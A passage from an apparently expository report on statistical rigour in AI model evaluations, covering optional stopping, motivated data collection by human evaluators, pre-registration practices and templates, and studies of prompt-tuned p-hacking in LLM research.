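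A calculation for A and B shows why early stops depend so much on the prior. Suppose the evaluator treats all leads as equally probable beforehand, although the true leads between such models follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator stops as soon as the calculated probability that B is better reaches 97.5%:

| Questions when the calculated probability reaches 97.5% | Correct probability that B is better |
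|---|---|
| 200 | 83% |
| 400 | 89% |
| 2,170 | 96% |

A planned sample of 200 that happened to give 97.5% would be just as misleading, so the error comes from the prior and not from the stopping rule. But the rule ends many runs when there are too few data to correct a bad prior. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that even someone who believes their own prior should accept that optional stopping makes the result more sensitive to it. The optstop tool, which relies on the stopping rule principle, depends on its prior in the same way when it stops early.

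Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Quentin Gronau and Joachim Vandekerckhove defended the stopping rule principle again in a 2019 preprint. The Bayesian Spectacles post *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* presents the preprint's argument that a detective never adjusts the evidence for when the investigation ended, and that animals and spam filters don't do so when they learn. The post accepts that tests of whether an effect is positive or negative can go wrong, and shows three simulated data sets with no effect in which the odds between the two drift like a p-value. If one of the hypotheses is that there is no effect, the odds increasingly favour it.

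The detective comparison is persuasive for someone who sees all the evidence as it arrives. It is less relevant to priors, which are de Heide and Grünwald's concern, and it does not apply to a reader who depends on the detective's report.

### After 200 more questions

In the earlier example, B won 30 of 50 disagreements on the first 200 questions and 30 of 50 on the 200 that the disappointed evaluator added. Suppose another evaluator planned on 400 questions from the start and got the same results.

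| Measure of B's 5-point lead | First 200 questions | 400 questions, planned | 400 questions, extended after disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.044 before correction |
| False-positive rate of the procedure | 5% | 5% | 6.4% to 8.3% |
| Odds for a 5-point lead against equality | 2.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Odds for an unknown lead, usually within 5 points, against equality | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
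| Odds for any win rate from 0% to 100% against equality | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

*The fourth row uses a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 5 points for B's lead. The last row treats every win rate for B as equally probable beforehand. All odds assume that equality and a difference were equally probable before the run.*

By Mayo's standard, only the planned result is significant. By the likelihood principle, the planned and extended results are equally strong, and the evaluator did nothing wrong by continuing. But that does not justify announcing that B is better. The odds of 7.5 to 1 assume that someone named a lead of exactly 5 points before the run. With the more realistic prior in the fourth row, the odds are 2.2 to 1, which leaves a 31% probability that the models are equal. With the widest prior, the data slightly favour equality.

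An evaluator who wants to ignore the stopping rule therefore has to accept the rest of the Bayesian analysis. Citing the likelihood principle to excuse extra data in an ordinary significance test combines two methods that contradict each other. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* supports the use of Bayes factors, but it also says that leaving the stopping rule out of a frequentist analysis is little better than inventing data.

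The prior also changes the estimated size of the lead. If the prior for B's lead is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate after 400 questions is 4.0 points instead of 5. An evaluator who stopped at 200 questions with an observed lead of 8.7 points would estimate 5.8. If the prior is right, these estimates are correct on average, even among runs that stopped early. A Bayesian can therefore correct for the exaggeration without knowing the stopping rule, but will correct too little if the prior is too wide.

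The two approaches suit different decisions. A regulator choosing a procedure for many developers wants to know how often false claims will pass, which depends on the stopping rule. A customer choosing between A and B has one set of results and needs the probability that B is better. The customer could use the Bayesian answer if the prior is reasonable and the developer has published all the results.

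### When the reader sees less than the evaluator

Both sides agree that the stopping rule matters if the reader does not get the full data. Suppose a developer announces only that B is significantly better than A. The reader's evidence is then the announcement itself, and its likelihood depends on how the developer reached it:

| How the announcement came about | Chance if the models are equal | Chance if B is 5 points better | Ratio |
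|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 400 questions | 2.5% | 52% | 21 |
| A test at 200 questions and, if necessary, at 400 | 4.2% | 56% | 13 |
| Ten separate tests at 400 questions, of which any success leads to an announcement | 22% | over 99% | 4.5 |

In the last row, the reader does not know about the failed attempts. The likelihood principle does not help, because it concerns the data the reader receives, and the developer has filtered them. Several commenters on *Beautiful Probability* raise this point against the example of the two medical researchers. If the second researcher would publish only after passing 60%, similar studies that never passed 60% would be missing from the record. The other side correctly replies that this problem comes from selective publication, not from the stopping rule. But the same developer often controls both, and a reader of one published comparison cannot separate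 their effects.

The stopping terms also fail to cancel if the decision used relevant information missing from the report. An evaluator might stop at 200 questions because B has just done badly on a private test, or add 200 more after learning that B's developer trained it on similar questions. The probability of stopping then depends on how good B is, even given all the published answers. One commenter describes this as the exception that would force a Bayesian to model the researcher's reasons.

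Gelman agrees that running an experiment until it reaches significance is not cheating from a Bayesian standpoint, but he adds that the stopping rule can be ignored only if the statistical model allows for changes over time. Such changes occur in an AI evaluation if, for example, the provider updates model B between the two batches or the questions are not in random order. Gelman also notes that anyone checking the statistical model has to take the stopping rule into account, because the check compares the real data with simulated data, and the simulation has to stop by the same rule.

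## Motivated data collection and what pre-registration changes

Data collection is *motivated* when the decision to continue or stop depends on whether the evaluator likes the result so far. For example, a developer who reports that model B beat model A on 400 questions may have stopped there because that was the planned sample size, or because B had just moved ahead. One test is to ask whether the evaluator would still have added data if an equally wide interval had favoured the answer they hoped for. The intervals must be equally wide because a narrower one would itself be a good reason to stop.

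### Four cases

Suppose the evaluator works for B's developer and has run 200 questions, and the models disagree on 25% of them. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from 1.2 to 14.8 points if B leads by 8 points, and from −14.8 to −1.2 if B trails by 8. Both intervals have a half-width of 6.8 points, so an evaluator who cares only about precision would make the same decision about adding questions in either case.

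| Result after 200 questions | Decision | Counterfactual question | What "no" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B trails by 8 | adds 200 questions | Would they have added data if B led by 8? | They want to escape a bad result |
| B leads by 8 | stops | Would they have stopped if B trailed by 8? | They want to protect a good result |
| B leads by 8 | adds 200 questions | Would they have added data if B trailed by 8? | They hold good news to a higher standard |
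| B trails by 8 | stops | Would they have stopped if B led by 8? | They hold good news to a higher standard |

A single decision is weak evidence of motivated data collection. The evaluator in the first row may have wanted a half-width of 5 points all along, and would then have added the same 200 questions if B had been ahead. The last two rows are more informative, because an evaluator who risks a good result or accepts a bad one is probably not deciding based on the result they want.

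Whether an evaluator welcomes a result depends on what they can announce as well as on which model is ahead. In the running example, B leads by 5 points, with an interval from −2 to 12. That result is unwelcome to B's developer, who cannot claim a win, but welcome to A's developer.

An outsider can sometimes tell from a series of evaluations, though not from a single one, whether a developer's decisions to add data depended on whether the first results were welcome. Suppose a developer has run 30 comparisons with first confidence intervals of similar width, and half of the results were welcome and half unwelcome. If the developer added data to 11 of the unwelcome comparisons and only 3 of the welcome ones, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.009, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This check requires a log of every first interval, including those from comparisons that the developer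 never published.

### Unequal standards for good and bad news

In 2007, Yudkowsky named the two temptations *motivated stopping* and *motivated continuation*. According to the summary that MinibearRex reposted on LessWrong, people who like or dislike where the evidence points are tempted to stop searching too soon or to insist that they need more evidence. Yudkowsky's example of continuation is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who consulted for tobacco firms and maintained that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer.

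Yudkowsky also suggested how to recognise each temptation. Stopping is suspicious when someone has reached a comfortable conclusion and could still collect plenty of evidence quickly and cheaply. For example, an evaluator might stop at 200 short questions with B ahead, when another 200 would take an afternoon. Continuing is suspicious when someone who dislikes the evidence so far asks for more of a kind that is slow and expensive to collect. An evaluator might respond to a poor score, for instance, by calling for a new set of week-long agent tasks that nobody can build before the product launch.

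The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested the idea in a 1992 experiment. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a description of it by Dan Gilbert, another psychologist. Participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same evidence.

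Participants for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. In another experiment, participants looked at information about two students until they could say which was more intelligent. They needed less information to decide that a dislikeable student was the less intelligent one than to decide that he was the more intelligent one.

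These participants were not trained evaluators and had no formula for deciding when they had enough evidence. But both groups saw the same blank paper, so the strip experiment is very close to the counterfactual test, and the amount of evidence people collected in it depended on what they hoped to find.

Kunda (1990) describes how motivated reasoning can happen without dishonesty. People who want to be accurate use the reasoning strategies they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the ones most likely to produce it. A stopping rule is one such strategy. An evaluator can make equally reasonable arguments for stopping at 200 questions and for going on to 400, and may sincerely believe whichever one supports the conclusion they want.

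Unequal scrutiny can also be justified. If 20 earlier comparisons had put B ahead, a result that put B 8 points behind might well come from a bug, and a sensible evaluator would investigate it more closely than another win. A safety evaluator who thinks that missing a dangerous capability is much worse than a false alarm might double the sample after every reassuring result and never after an alarming one. That reason existed before the run and doesn't depend on which result the evaluator hoped for. However, a motivated evaluator can give the same kinds of reasons after seeing the result.

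### What psychologists admit

The best-known evidence on how often researchers extend their samples is a survey of psychologists at US universities that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2012. More than 2,000 people answered questions about ten questionable research practices. In the control group, 55.9% said they had at least once decided whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. Only 15.6% said they had stopped collecting data earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for.

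Other respondents learned that the researchers would give more to charity if their answers were truthful, as judged by a scoring method. In this group, the share who admitted to stopping early rose to 22.5%, but the share who admitted to deciding to collect more data hardly changed, at 58.0%. Respondents seem to have been somewhat embarrassed about stopping early but not about collecting more data.

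Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017), in *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists*, repeated the survey in Italy and obtained further figures from the US one. Of the US psychologists who admitted deciding to collect more data after seeing the results, 78% called the practice defensible and 1% called it indefensible. In Italy, 53.2% admitted it, and only 31 of 222 respondents called it indefensible. Among non-users, 28% called it indefensible, compared with 51% to 78% for each of the other seven more common practices. Agnoli and colleagues take this as a sign that many researchers do not know the practice's statistical consequences.

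Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, argue that the US survey was misleading in two ways, the first being its wording. They think nobody could honestly deny having seen a result before deciding whether to collect more data, since all research builds on earlier results. The question did not specify whether the new data belonged to the same study or a follow-up. It also covered researchers who had planned their interim looks and corrected for them.

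Fiedler and Schwarz's second objection is that having done something once is different from doing it regularly. They therefore asked 1,138 German psychologists whether they had ever used each practice and, if so, in what share of their published findings. 47% had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but this had happened in only about 10% of all findings. Across the ten practices, the share of researchers who admitted to them was about five times the share of findings affected.

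This is a fair correction to any claim that most psychology findings involve these practices, but it is weaker evidence about how many researchers use them. Fiedler and Schwarz also reported that German psychologists admitted to far less than US psychologists, but Agnoli and colleagues point out that they had used the wrong US figures, which included guesses about other researchers. With the correct figures, respondents admitted to an average of 29.9% of the practices in the United States, 27.3% in Italy and 25.5% in Germany. An average over all published findings can also hide where the problem is concentrated. Researchers extend a sample to reach significance only when the first result falls short, so the practice could be rare overall and still common among barely significant findings.

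The German version of the question was whether researchers had collected more data *in order to* make non-significant results significant. This wording rules out follow-up studies, but it also makes the answer depend on motive. A researcher who always runs more participants after a non-significant result, to get a clearer answer, could truthfully say no. The German question therefore counts too few people, since it leaves out those who follow a harmful rule for innocent reasons, while the US question includes people with a valid plan and so counts too many. Neither question was about whether researchers added data because the interval was too wide.

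*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post by Jessica on Gelman's blog, describes a much smaller study in which researchers asked six doctoral students in machine learning what else they would have tried if their model's test score had been lower than expected. Three described steps that could have made the reported score unreliable, such as retuning the model and testing it again on the same data.

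### A neutral evaluator with a bad rule

Motive and rule are separate, and only the rule affects the error rate. Compare a neutral evaluator, who adds 200 questions whenever the first interval includes zero, with one who hopes for B and adds 200 questions unless B is already significantly ahead. A third evaluator also hopes for B but has committed to 400 questions and a single test:

| Evaluator | Wrongly announces B | Wrongly announces A | Average reported lead if B's true lead is 3 points |
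|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, extends if the interval includes zero | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.4 |
| Hopes for B, extends unless B is significantly ahead | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.4 |
| Hopes for B, fixed sample of 400 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0 |

*The two middle columns assume that the models are equally good. All rows assume that each evaluator reports the final result whatever it is, and that the models disagree on 25% of questions.*

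The neutral evaluator wrongly announces B exactly as often as the partisan with a flexible sample, but makes more false announcements in total because they accept an early result in favour of either model. That partisan's errors are more one-sided, so if the models are equal, their average reported lead for B is 0.1 points, while the neutral evaluator's is zero. The partisan with a fixed sample has the same error rates as anyone else who commits to 400 questions, because the evaluator's hopes do not affect B's answers.

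Motive would therefore hardly matter if every evaluator wrote down a stopping rule and followed it, but the rule is often unwritten, so readers have to guess what the evaluator would have done with other results. A neutral evaluator has little reason to change the rule during the run, while a partisan might add a third batch if the second fell just short, and then a fourth. With five looks at equally spaced sample sizes, the chance of wrongly announcing B rises to about 7%. The reader would see only the final sample, which doesn't show how many more batches the evaluator would have been willing to run.

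Committing to a sample size removes only one way for an evaluator to influence the result. An evaluator who hopes for B can still choose a prompt that favours B, or look for marking errors only among the answers that B got wrong. The evaluator has to prevent these other kinds of influence separately.

### Writing the rule down

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed six requirements for authors. The first was that authors decide on a rule for ending data collection before they begin it, and report the rule in the article. Fuchs et al. (2012) asked psychologists about the proposal and found that they supported every requirement as a standard of good practice except a minimum of 20 observations per group. The psychologists were less willing to make the requirements conditions of publication.

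Pre-registration goes further by putting the rule in a time-stamped record before the evaluator sees the data. Readers can then apply the written rule to work out what the evaluator would have done if B had been ahead. If the rule called for more questions, adding them is no longer a reason to suspect the evaluator's motives. If the evaluator did something else, anyone who compares the record with the report can see the difference, and the evaluator needs to explain it.

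These benefits depend on how much the pre-registration specifies. One evaluator might write, "We will start with 200 questions and collect more if needed." Another might write, "We will ask the questions in random order. After 200 questions, and after every further 100, a script will calculate the half-width of the paired 95% interval for the difference between the models. We will stop when the half-width is 5 points or less, or at 600 questions. We will report the final interval whatever the result."

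| Result after 200 questions | "More if needed" | Width target of 5 points, maximum of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| B trails by 8, models disagree on 25% | may stop or continue | continues, probably to 400 |
| B leads by 8, models disagree on 25% | may stop or continue | continues, probably to 400 |
| B leads by 2, models disagree on 10% | may stop or continue | stops |
| B leads by 5, models disagree on 45% | may stop or continue | continues, probably to 600 |

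The first plan permits every decision in the table, including motivated ones. An evaluator could continue collecting data in the first row and stop in the second without violating the plan. The phrase "if needed" can refer to precision or to significance, as can "the interval is too wide".

Under the second plan, the width target leads to the same decision in the first two rows. The maximum applies if the target is too ambitious. In the last row, the half-width at 600 questions would still be about 5.4 points, and the evaluator would have to report that interval instead of continuing until the lead looked better. Stating the analysis in advance also matters, because an evaluator who has fixed only the sample can still choose between a paired and an unpaired interval, or between two ways of scoring unfinished answers.

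Registration shows that an evaluator chose a rule before seeing the data, but it doesn't improve the rule. The uncorrected two-look rule has a false-positive rate of 8.3% whether or not the evaluator registers it. Registration lets a reader calculate that rate and discount the result accordingly.

A time stamp also cannot prove that the evaluator had not already run the questions. One student in the machine-learning study worried that people could lie about this, and Jessica concedes that pre-registration is "still an honor system". Pre-registration works better against self-deception than against fraud. Someone who wants to cheat can run the evaluation first and register a plan that fits the result. But if someone sincerely believes they would have added data anyway, the record makes it much harder to misremember what they planned.

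### Do registered studies give different results?

The most striking evidence for pre-registration comes from medical trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large trials of heart-disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their trials, only 2 found one. Registration prevented researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results, but other things also changed. For example, standard care improved, which made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

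In psychology, whether registered studies report fewer positive results depends on the kind of registration. Under the *registered report* format, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 ordinary pre-registered studies with 193 that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects.

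One explanation is that an ordinary pre-registration still lets researchers shelve a disappointing study and journals reject it, while a registered report prevents both. Researchers may also use registered reports to test claims they already doubt, which would lower the success rate too. For a comparison of A and B, the difference between the two formats suggests that a registered stopping rule should come with a commitment to publish. Without that commitment, a developer could follow the rule in ten comparisons and publish only the one that B won.

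### How often researchers follow their plans

Many registered plans are too vague to rule much out. Bakker and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared 53 free-format plans with 53 written in a structured format that asked detailed questions and included a check for completeness. The structured plans left researchers fewer choices to make later, but neither format removed all of them. People who read the same plan agreed on the number of hypotheses in it only 14% of the time. Readers can't check whether a study's hypotheses changed if they can't identify them in the plan.

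Researchers also depart from their plans, often without mentioning it. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies from *Psychological Science* articles with a pre-registration badge. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Departures were most common in sample size, exclusion criteria and statistical analysis. In *Preregistration specificity and adherence* (2021), a review of gambling research, Heirene and colleagues found undeclared departures in 13 of 20 articles and preprints with a registered plan.

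These figures count departures of every size. A psychologist who planned for 200 participants and ended up with 203 has departed from the plan, but this has no real effect on the error rate. The psychology studies also came from the first few years of pre-registration, when authors had little guidance on how to report changes. Still, a badge or a link to a registration does not show that the authors did what they had planned. A reader who does not compare the two documents may trust the result more than they should.

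Claesen and colleagues could count the departures only because the plans had been registered. Readers of an unregistered study cannot check whether the final sample was the intended one. AI evaluators should also find it easier than psychologists to keep to a sample size, since they don't depend on participants who may cancel or fail to turn up. An evaluator who registered 400 questions and reports 460 probably chose to add the other 60, and a reader can reasonably ask why.

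### Can registration help if the theory is weak?

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that the emphasis on registration is misplaced, because a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the statistical model represents the theory well. If the model is only loosely linked to the theory, a registered prediction that comes true is little better evidence than an unregistered one, because the theory did not require that prediction. A strong theory already leaves a researcher little freedom, since it determines what to measure and what to expect. Szollosi and colleagues also doubt that registration makes researchers think more carefully about their theories, and they warn against treating it as a mark of good science.

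This is a serious objection when the goal is to explain something. Suppose a developer claims that B reasons better than A and registers a comparison on 2,170 questions. If B's training data contained many of those questions, B may win by a wide margin even though the plan is flawless and the claim is false, and no stopping rule can reveal the problem. A field that rewarded registration but ignored the quality of its benchmarks would get precise results that don't answer the questions it cares about.

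The objection is weaker against registering a sample size for a narrower claim. The claim "B scores higher than A on questions from this pool" needs no theory of reasoning, and its false-positive rate depends directly on when the evaluator stops collecting data. Szollosi and colleagues show that registration is not enough to support a broad claim, but an unplanned extension of the sample still weakens the narrow claim that the broad one rests on. An evaluator can set a stopping rule in an afternoon, but supporting the broad claim also requires a benchmark that measures reasoning, which may take years to design.

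### When to depart from the plan

If registration made every departure unacceptable, it would force evaluators to carry out plans that they knew to be wrong. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that a departure can make a conclusion more valid as well as less severely tested, so researchers should report what they changed and evaluate the effect on both. He discusses five situations in which departures arise. Each has an equivalent in a comparison of A and B with a registered sample of 400 questions:

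| Situation | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The provider withdraws model A after 310 questions | Analyse the 310 and explain why the run ended |
| Error in the plan | The benchmark has only 380 questions once the evaluator removes duplicates | Use all 380 |
| Missing information | The plan does not say how to score a refusal | Report the result with refusals as wrong and with refusals left out |
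| Violated assumption | Many questions turn out to share a passage | Use a standard error that allows for the grouping |
| Failure of something the test relied on | The answer parser cannot read one model's format | Fix the parser and rescore both models |

The fourth change usually widens the interval, so an evaluator who hopes for a significant result gains nothing by making it. The fifth needs more care because an evaluator who hopes B will win is much more likely to discover a parser error when B is losing. The correction is then genuine but one-sided. The counterfactual question is again whether the evaluator would have inspected the answers if B had been ahead. A good safeguard is to check the same number of answers from both models and publish the scores before and after the correction.

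Adding questions beyond the registered number can be justified in the same way. Suppose an evaluator registered 400 questions to reach a half-width of 5 points, assuming the models would disagree on 25% of them. They disagree on 35%, so the half-width is 5.8 points. Reaching the stated target takes about 540 questions, so the evaluator adds 140, explains the wrong assumption, and reports the interval at both sample sizes. This barely affects the false-positive rate if the disagreement rate alone prompted the decision. An evaluator who registered only "400 questions" could add the same 140 after noticing that B's lead was just short of significance, and would have no recorded target to justify the addition.

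Even the first evaluator knew the score when deciding to continue, so a reader has to take the explanation partly on trust. The evaluator's past behaviour can help confirm or undermine it. The explanation would be hard to believe if the same evaluator had stopped an earlier comparison at 400 questions when B was clearly ahead, even though the target and the 35% disagreement were the same.

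## Pre-registering the sample of an AI evaluation

An evaluator can run 200 questions on a released model in private, look at the confidence interval, and then file a plan for a run that has already taken place. The model's provider may have a usage log, but readers of the report never see it. Readers of a registered medical trial can be fairly confident that nobody ran it in secret first, because a trial needs patients, staff and approval from an ethics board, and a full rehearsal would cost about as much as the trial itself.

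### Rehearsing in private

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and B's developer privately runs 1,000 questions, checking the lead after every 200. In about 7% of cases, B will be significantly ahead at one or more of these five checks. The developer can then register the number of questions at which B was ahead, run them again and report the result as planned. If the models repeat their answers, the second run will give the same result. The registered evaluation has a fixed sample and a single test, but the chance of wrongly declaring B better is about 7% instead of 2.5%.

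New questions would remove this advantage, because luck on the old questions does not carry over to them. If someone outside the company withholds the questions until the developer has registered the plan, the chance returns to 2.5%. This protects readers better than a time stamp alone.

An evaluator can also easily vary many things other than sample size. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question content and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could present three models that all showed the effect as a robustness check, and nothing in the published paper would reveal the other combinations. Likewise, an evaluator who registers a sample of 400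 questions but not the prompt has committed to very little.

Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who saw little benefit in registering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. She replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. She compares them with reviews of published studies, which researchers now often register even though the data already exist. Cheap runs do increase the need for a registered plan, but they also make the plan weaker evidence that the researcher had not already seen the results.

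### Three templates

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), who carried out the study of machine-learning students described in the previous section, made an early proposal for pre-registration in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. In predictive modelling, researchers train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. They can make the same model look good or bad by changing the question. In an earlier analysis of social media posts, a model was almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would be shared at least ten times, mainly because few posts are. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation.

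Hofman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to register the question, the outcome, the division of the data and the measure of success before training, and to register again before they use the test data. The student study relied on interviews, so it can't show how much bias registration prevents. But the two steps suit AI evaluations well, because an evaluator can tune the prompt and estimate the variance on one set of questions, then register the final prompt and sample size before running the remaining questions.

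*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for an entire evaluation, from setting goals to reviewing the results. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting data. The evaluator can make the record public or share it only with a trusted third party, which is useful when the tasks are dangerous. In the final report, the evaluator explains every departure from the plan.

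Two tasks in the protocol's outline bear on sample size, though no task is devoted to it. In the first phase, the evaluator defines success partly by the uncertainty of the main result, so a target such as plus or minus 5 points fits naturally there. In the fourth phase, the evaluator checks that the data follow the planned sampling strategy. Carro and colleagues cite too few data points as an example of a problem that planning should catch before an expensive run.

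They also expect evaluators to repeat the phases, setting new goals as they learn more. An evaluator with a wide interval could start a second cycle and register 200 more questions. This would be a genuine pre-registration, but if a significant first result would have ended the evaluation, pooling the two batches brings back the 8.3% false-positive rate. The first plan should therefore state what the evaluator will do if the uncertainty target is not met.

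Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan, to discourage people from registering a run they have already done. If an oversight body requires even a small change, the results of the earlier run no longer match the plan. This works only if someone with authority reads the plan, and most registries only store it. The protocol is also a poor fit for very short deadlines and routine evaluations, as its creators acknowledge. Evaluators in those situations could still register a paragraph about the sample.

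Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. It has fields for the exact model version, date of access, full text of every prompt, settings, and rules for retries and refusals. Researchers also declare that they have not begun collecting data, and describe their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts may be legitimate, but readers need to know the number to allow for the chance that the best one did well by luck. The equivalent disclosure for the sample would be how many questions the evaluator had already run on each model and the confidence interval at that point.

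The template allows staged designs, in which pilot data determine the sample size or the difficulty of the items, as long as the researcher writes the decision rules first. For example, a rule might be to switch to harder items if pilot accuracy is above 90%. A rule for adding data can take the same form, with a threshold for the width of the confidence interval instead of for accuracy.

### Registering before the model exists

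*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a protocol in which researchers settle their prompts and settings on current models, register the full analysis with a precise description of which future models are eligible, and run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers cannot rehearse in private on a model that nobody has built, whereas they could lie in a declaration about pilot work.

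They tested the protocol on two tasks where any positive finding had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, although the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models compared pairs of daily food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories, which is the later day about half the time. Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models from four providers with 11 configurations of prompt and settings. They counted a result as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs. Then they checked whether the same configuration also produced a hacked result on the next model to be released:

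| Task | Hacked results | Blocked by the next model | Carried over to the next model | Share of all results after the first model that were hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 26% | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 27% | 25% |

The last column, calculated from their published results, shows that on the peer reviews, a configuration that had hacked one model was more than twice as likely as an average configuration to hack the next, so the tuning partly transferred. On the food diaries, it was hardly more likely. Most of those hacks were probably luck, since a model that chose days at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Almost any fresh measurement would have blocked as many of them as testing on a new model did. But rerunning the same model on the same items adds little new information if the model mostly repeats its answers, so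 waiting for a new model is still useful when there are no new items.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on the new one. This agrees with the earlier results but adds little evidence, because all seven comparisons come from a single pair of models. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the share of configurations blocked would run from about 49% to 97%.

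The protection held up reasonably well against a researcher who chose the configuration strategically. At least 60% of hacks failed when the researcher registered either the most extreme configuration on the latest model or the one that had worked most often before. Restricting the eligible models to one provider lowered the share that failed to as little as 50%, though this was based on few cases. Waiting for a better model would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false finding. The median wait for the next model was about ten days.

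The protocol guards against tuned prompts more than against extended samples. It rules out the 1,000-question rehearsal, because nobody can measure a model's lead before the model exists. But once the provider releases the model, an evaluator who registered no sample size can test it on 100 items, look at the result and add more. The accompanying template has a field for the number of items and the dataset version, and that field matters more for preventing this than the list of eligible models does.

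The pre-registered sample also has to be large enough. With 100 diary pairs, a result must be at least 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only 2 of the 184 valid diary results reached that level. A result of 53% would need about 750 pairs to be significant. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but this means most of the diary hacks would not have passed an ordinary significance test.

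An evaluator who has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous cannot run the study on its successor instead. Registering the plan before getting access to the model gives similar protection, and government institutes that test models before release are in a good position to do this.

### What official guidance asks for

*Best Practice*, published in 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. The network's members are the European Union and nine national governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best Practice* defines pre-registration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluator starts setting up the model for testing, and calls this best practice.

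The network advises evaluators to use power analysis "where possible" to choose the number of items. It also recommends running each item several times, within the budget, and reporting an interval or standard error for every result. Its advice on designing and running evaluations includes no rule for when to stop or what to do if the interval is too wide.

The network advises evaluators to start with small runs to find bugs and check that results are "broadly in the expected range" before they pay for the full run, which makes early looks at the data routine. This is sensible, but the plan should state whether questions from these small runs count towards the final sample. The network also advises labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes this easier for others to check.

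The network also recommends keeping the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final result, and suggests 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the evaluation as a starting point. On a 500-question benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 questions for the reported score, with a confidence interval half-width of 8 to 10 points at a score of 50%, compared with 4.4 points for all 500. An evaluator with such a wide interval may be tempted to move tuning questions into the final sample, but those questions are no longer a fair test because the evaluator chose the prompt partly for its success on them. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so a large benchmark can reserve a much larger share of its questions for the final score.

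According to Carro and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends pre-registration as a gold standard but gives few details on how to do it. It covers benchmarks and *uplift studies*, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task. RAND is a research organisation rather than a regulator, but the document's audience includes developers whose models fall under the EU AI Act's evaluation requirements for systemic risk.

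### A registered trial that turned out too small

A recent uplift study shows how registration can keep planned and later analyses separate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. The researchers registered the trial before it began and the detailed statistical plan after it began, but before they learned which participants had used AI.

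| When the researchers planned the analysis | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Share of participants who completed all three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| After the start, before unblinding | Effect of AI on cell culture in different subgroups | No clear differences |
| After the planned analyses | Success on a typical task, from a model that pools all five | 1.42 times as high with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

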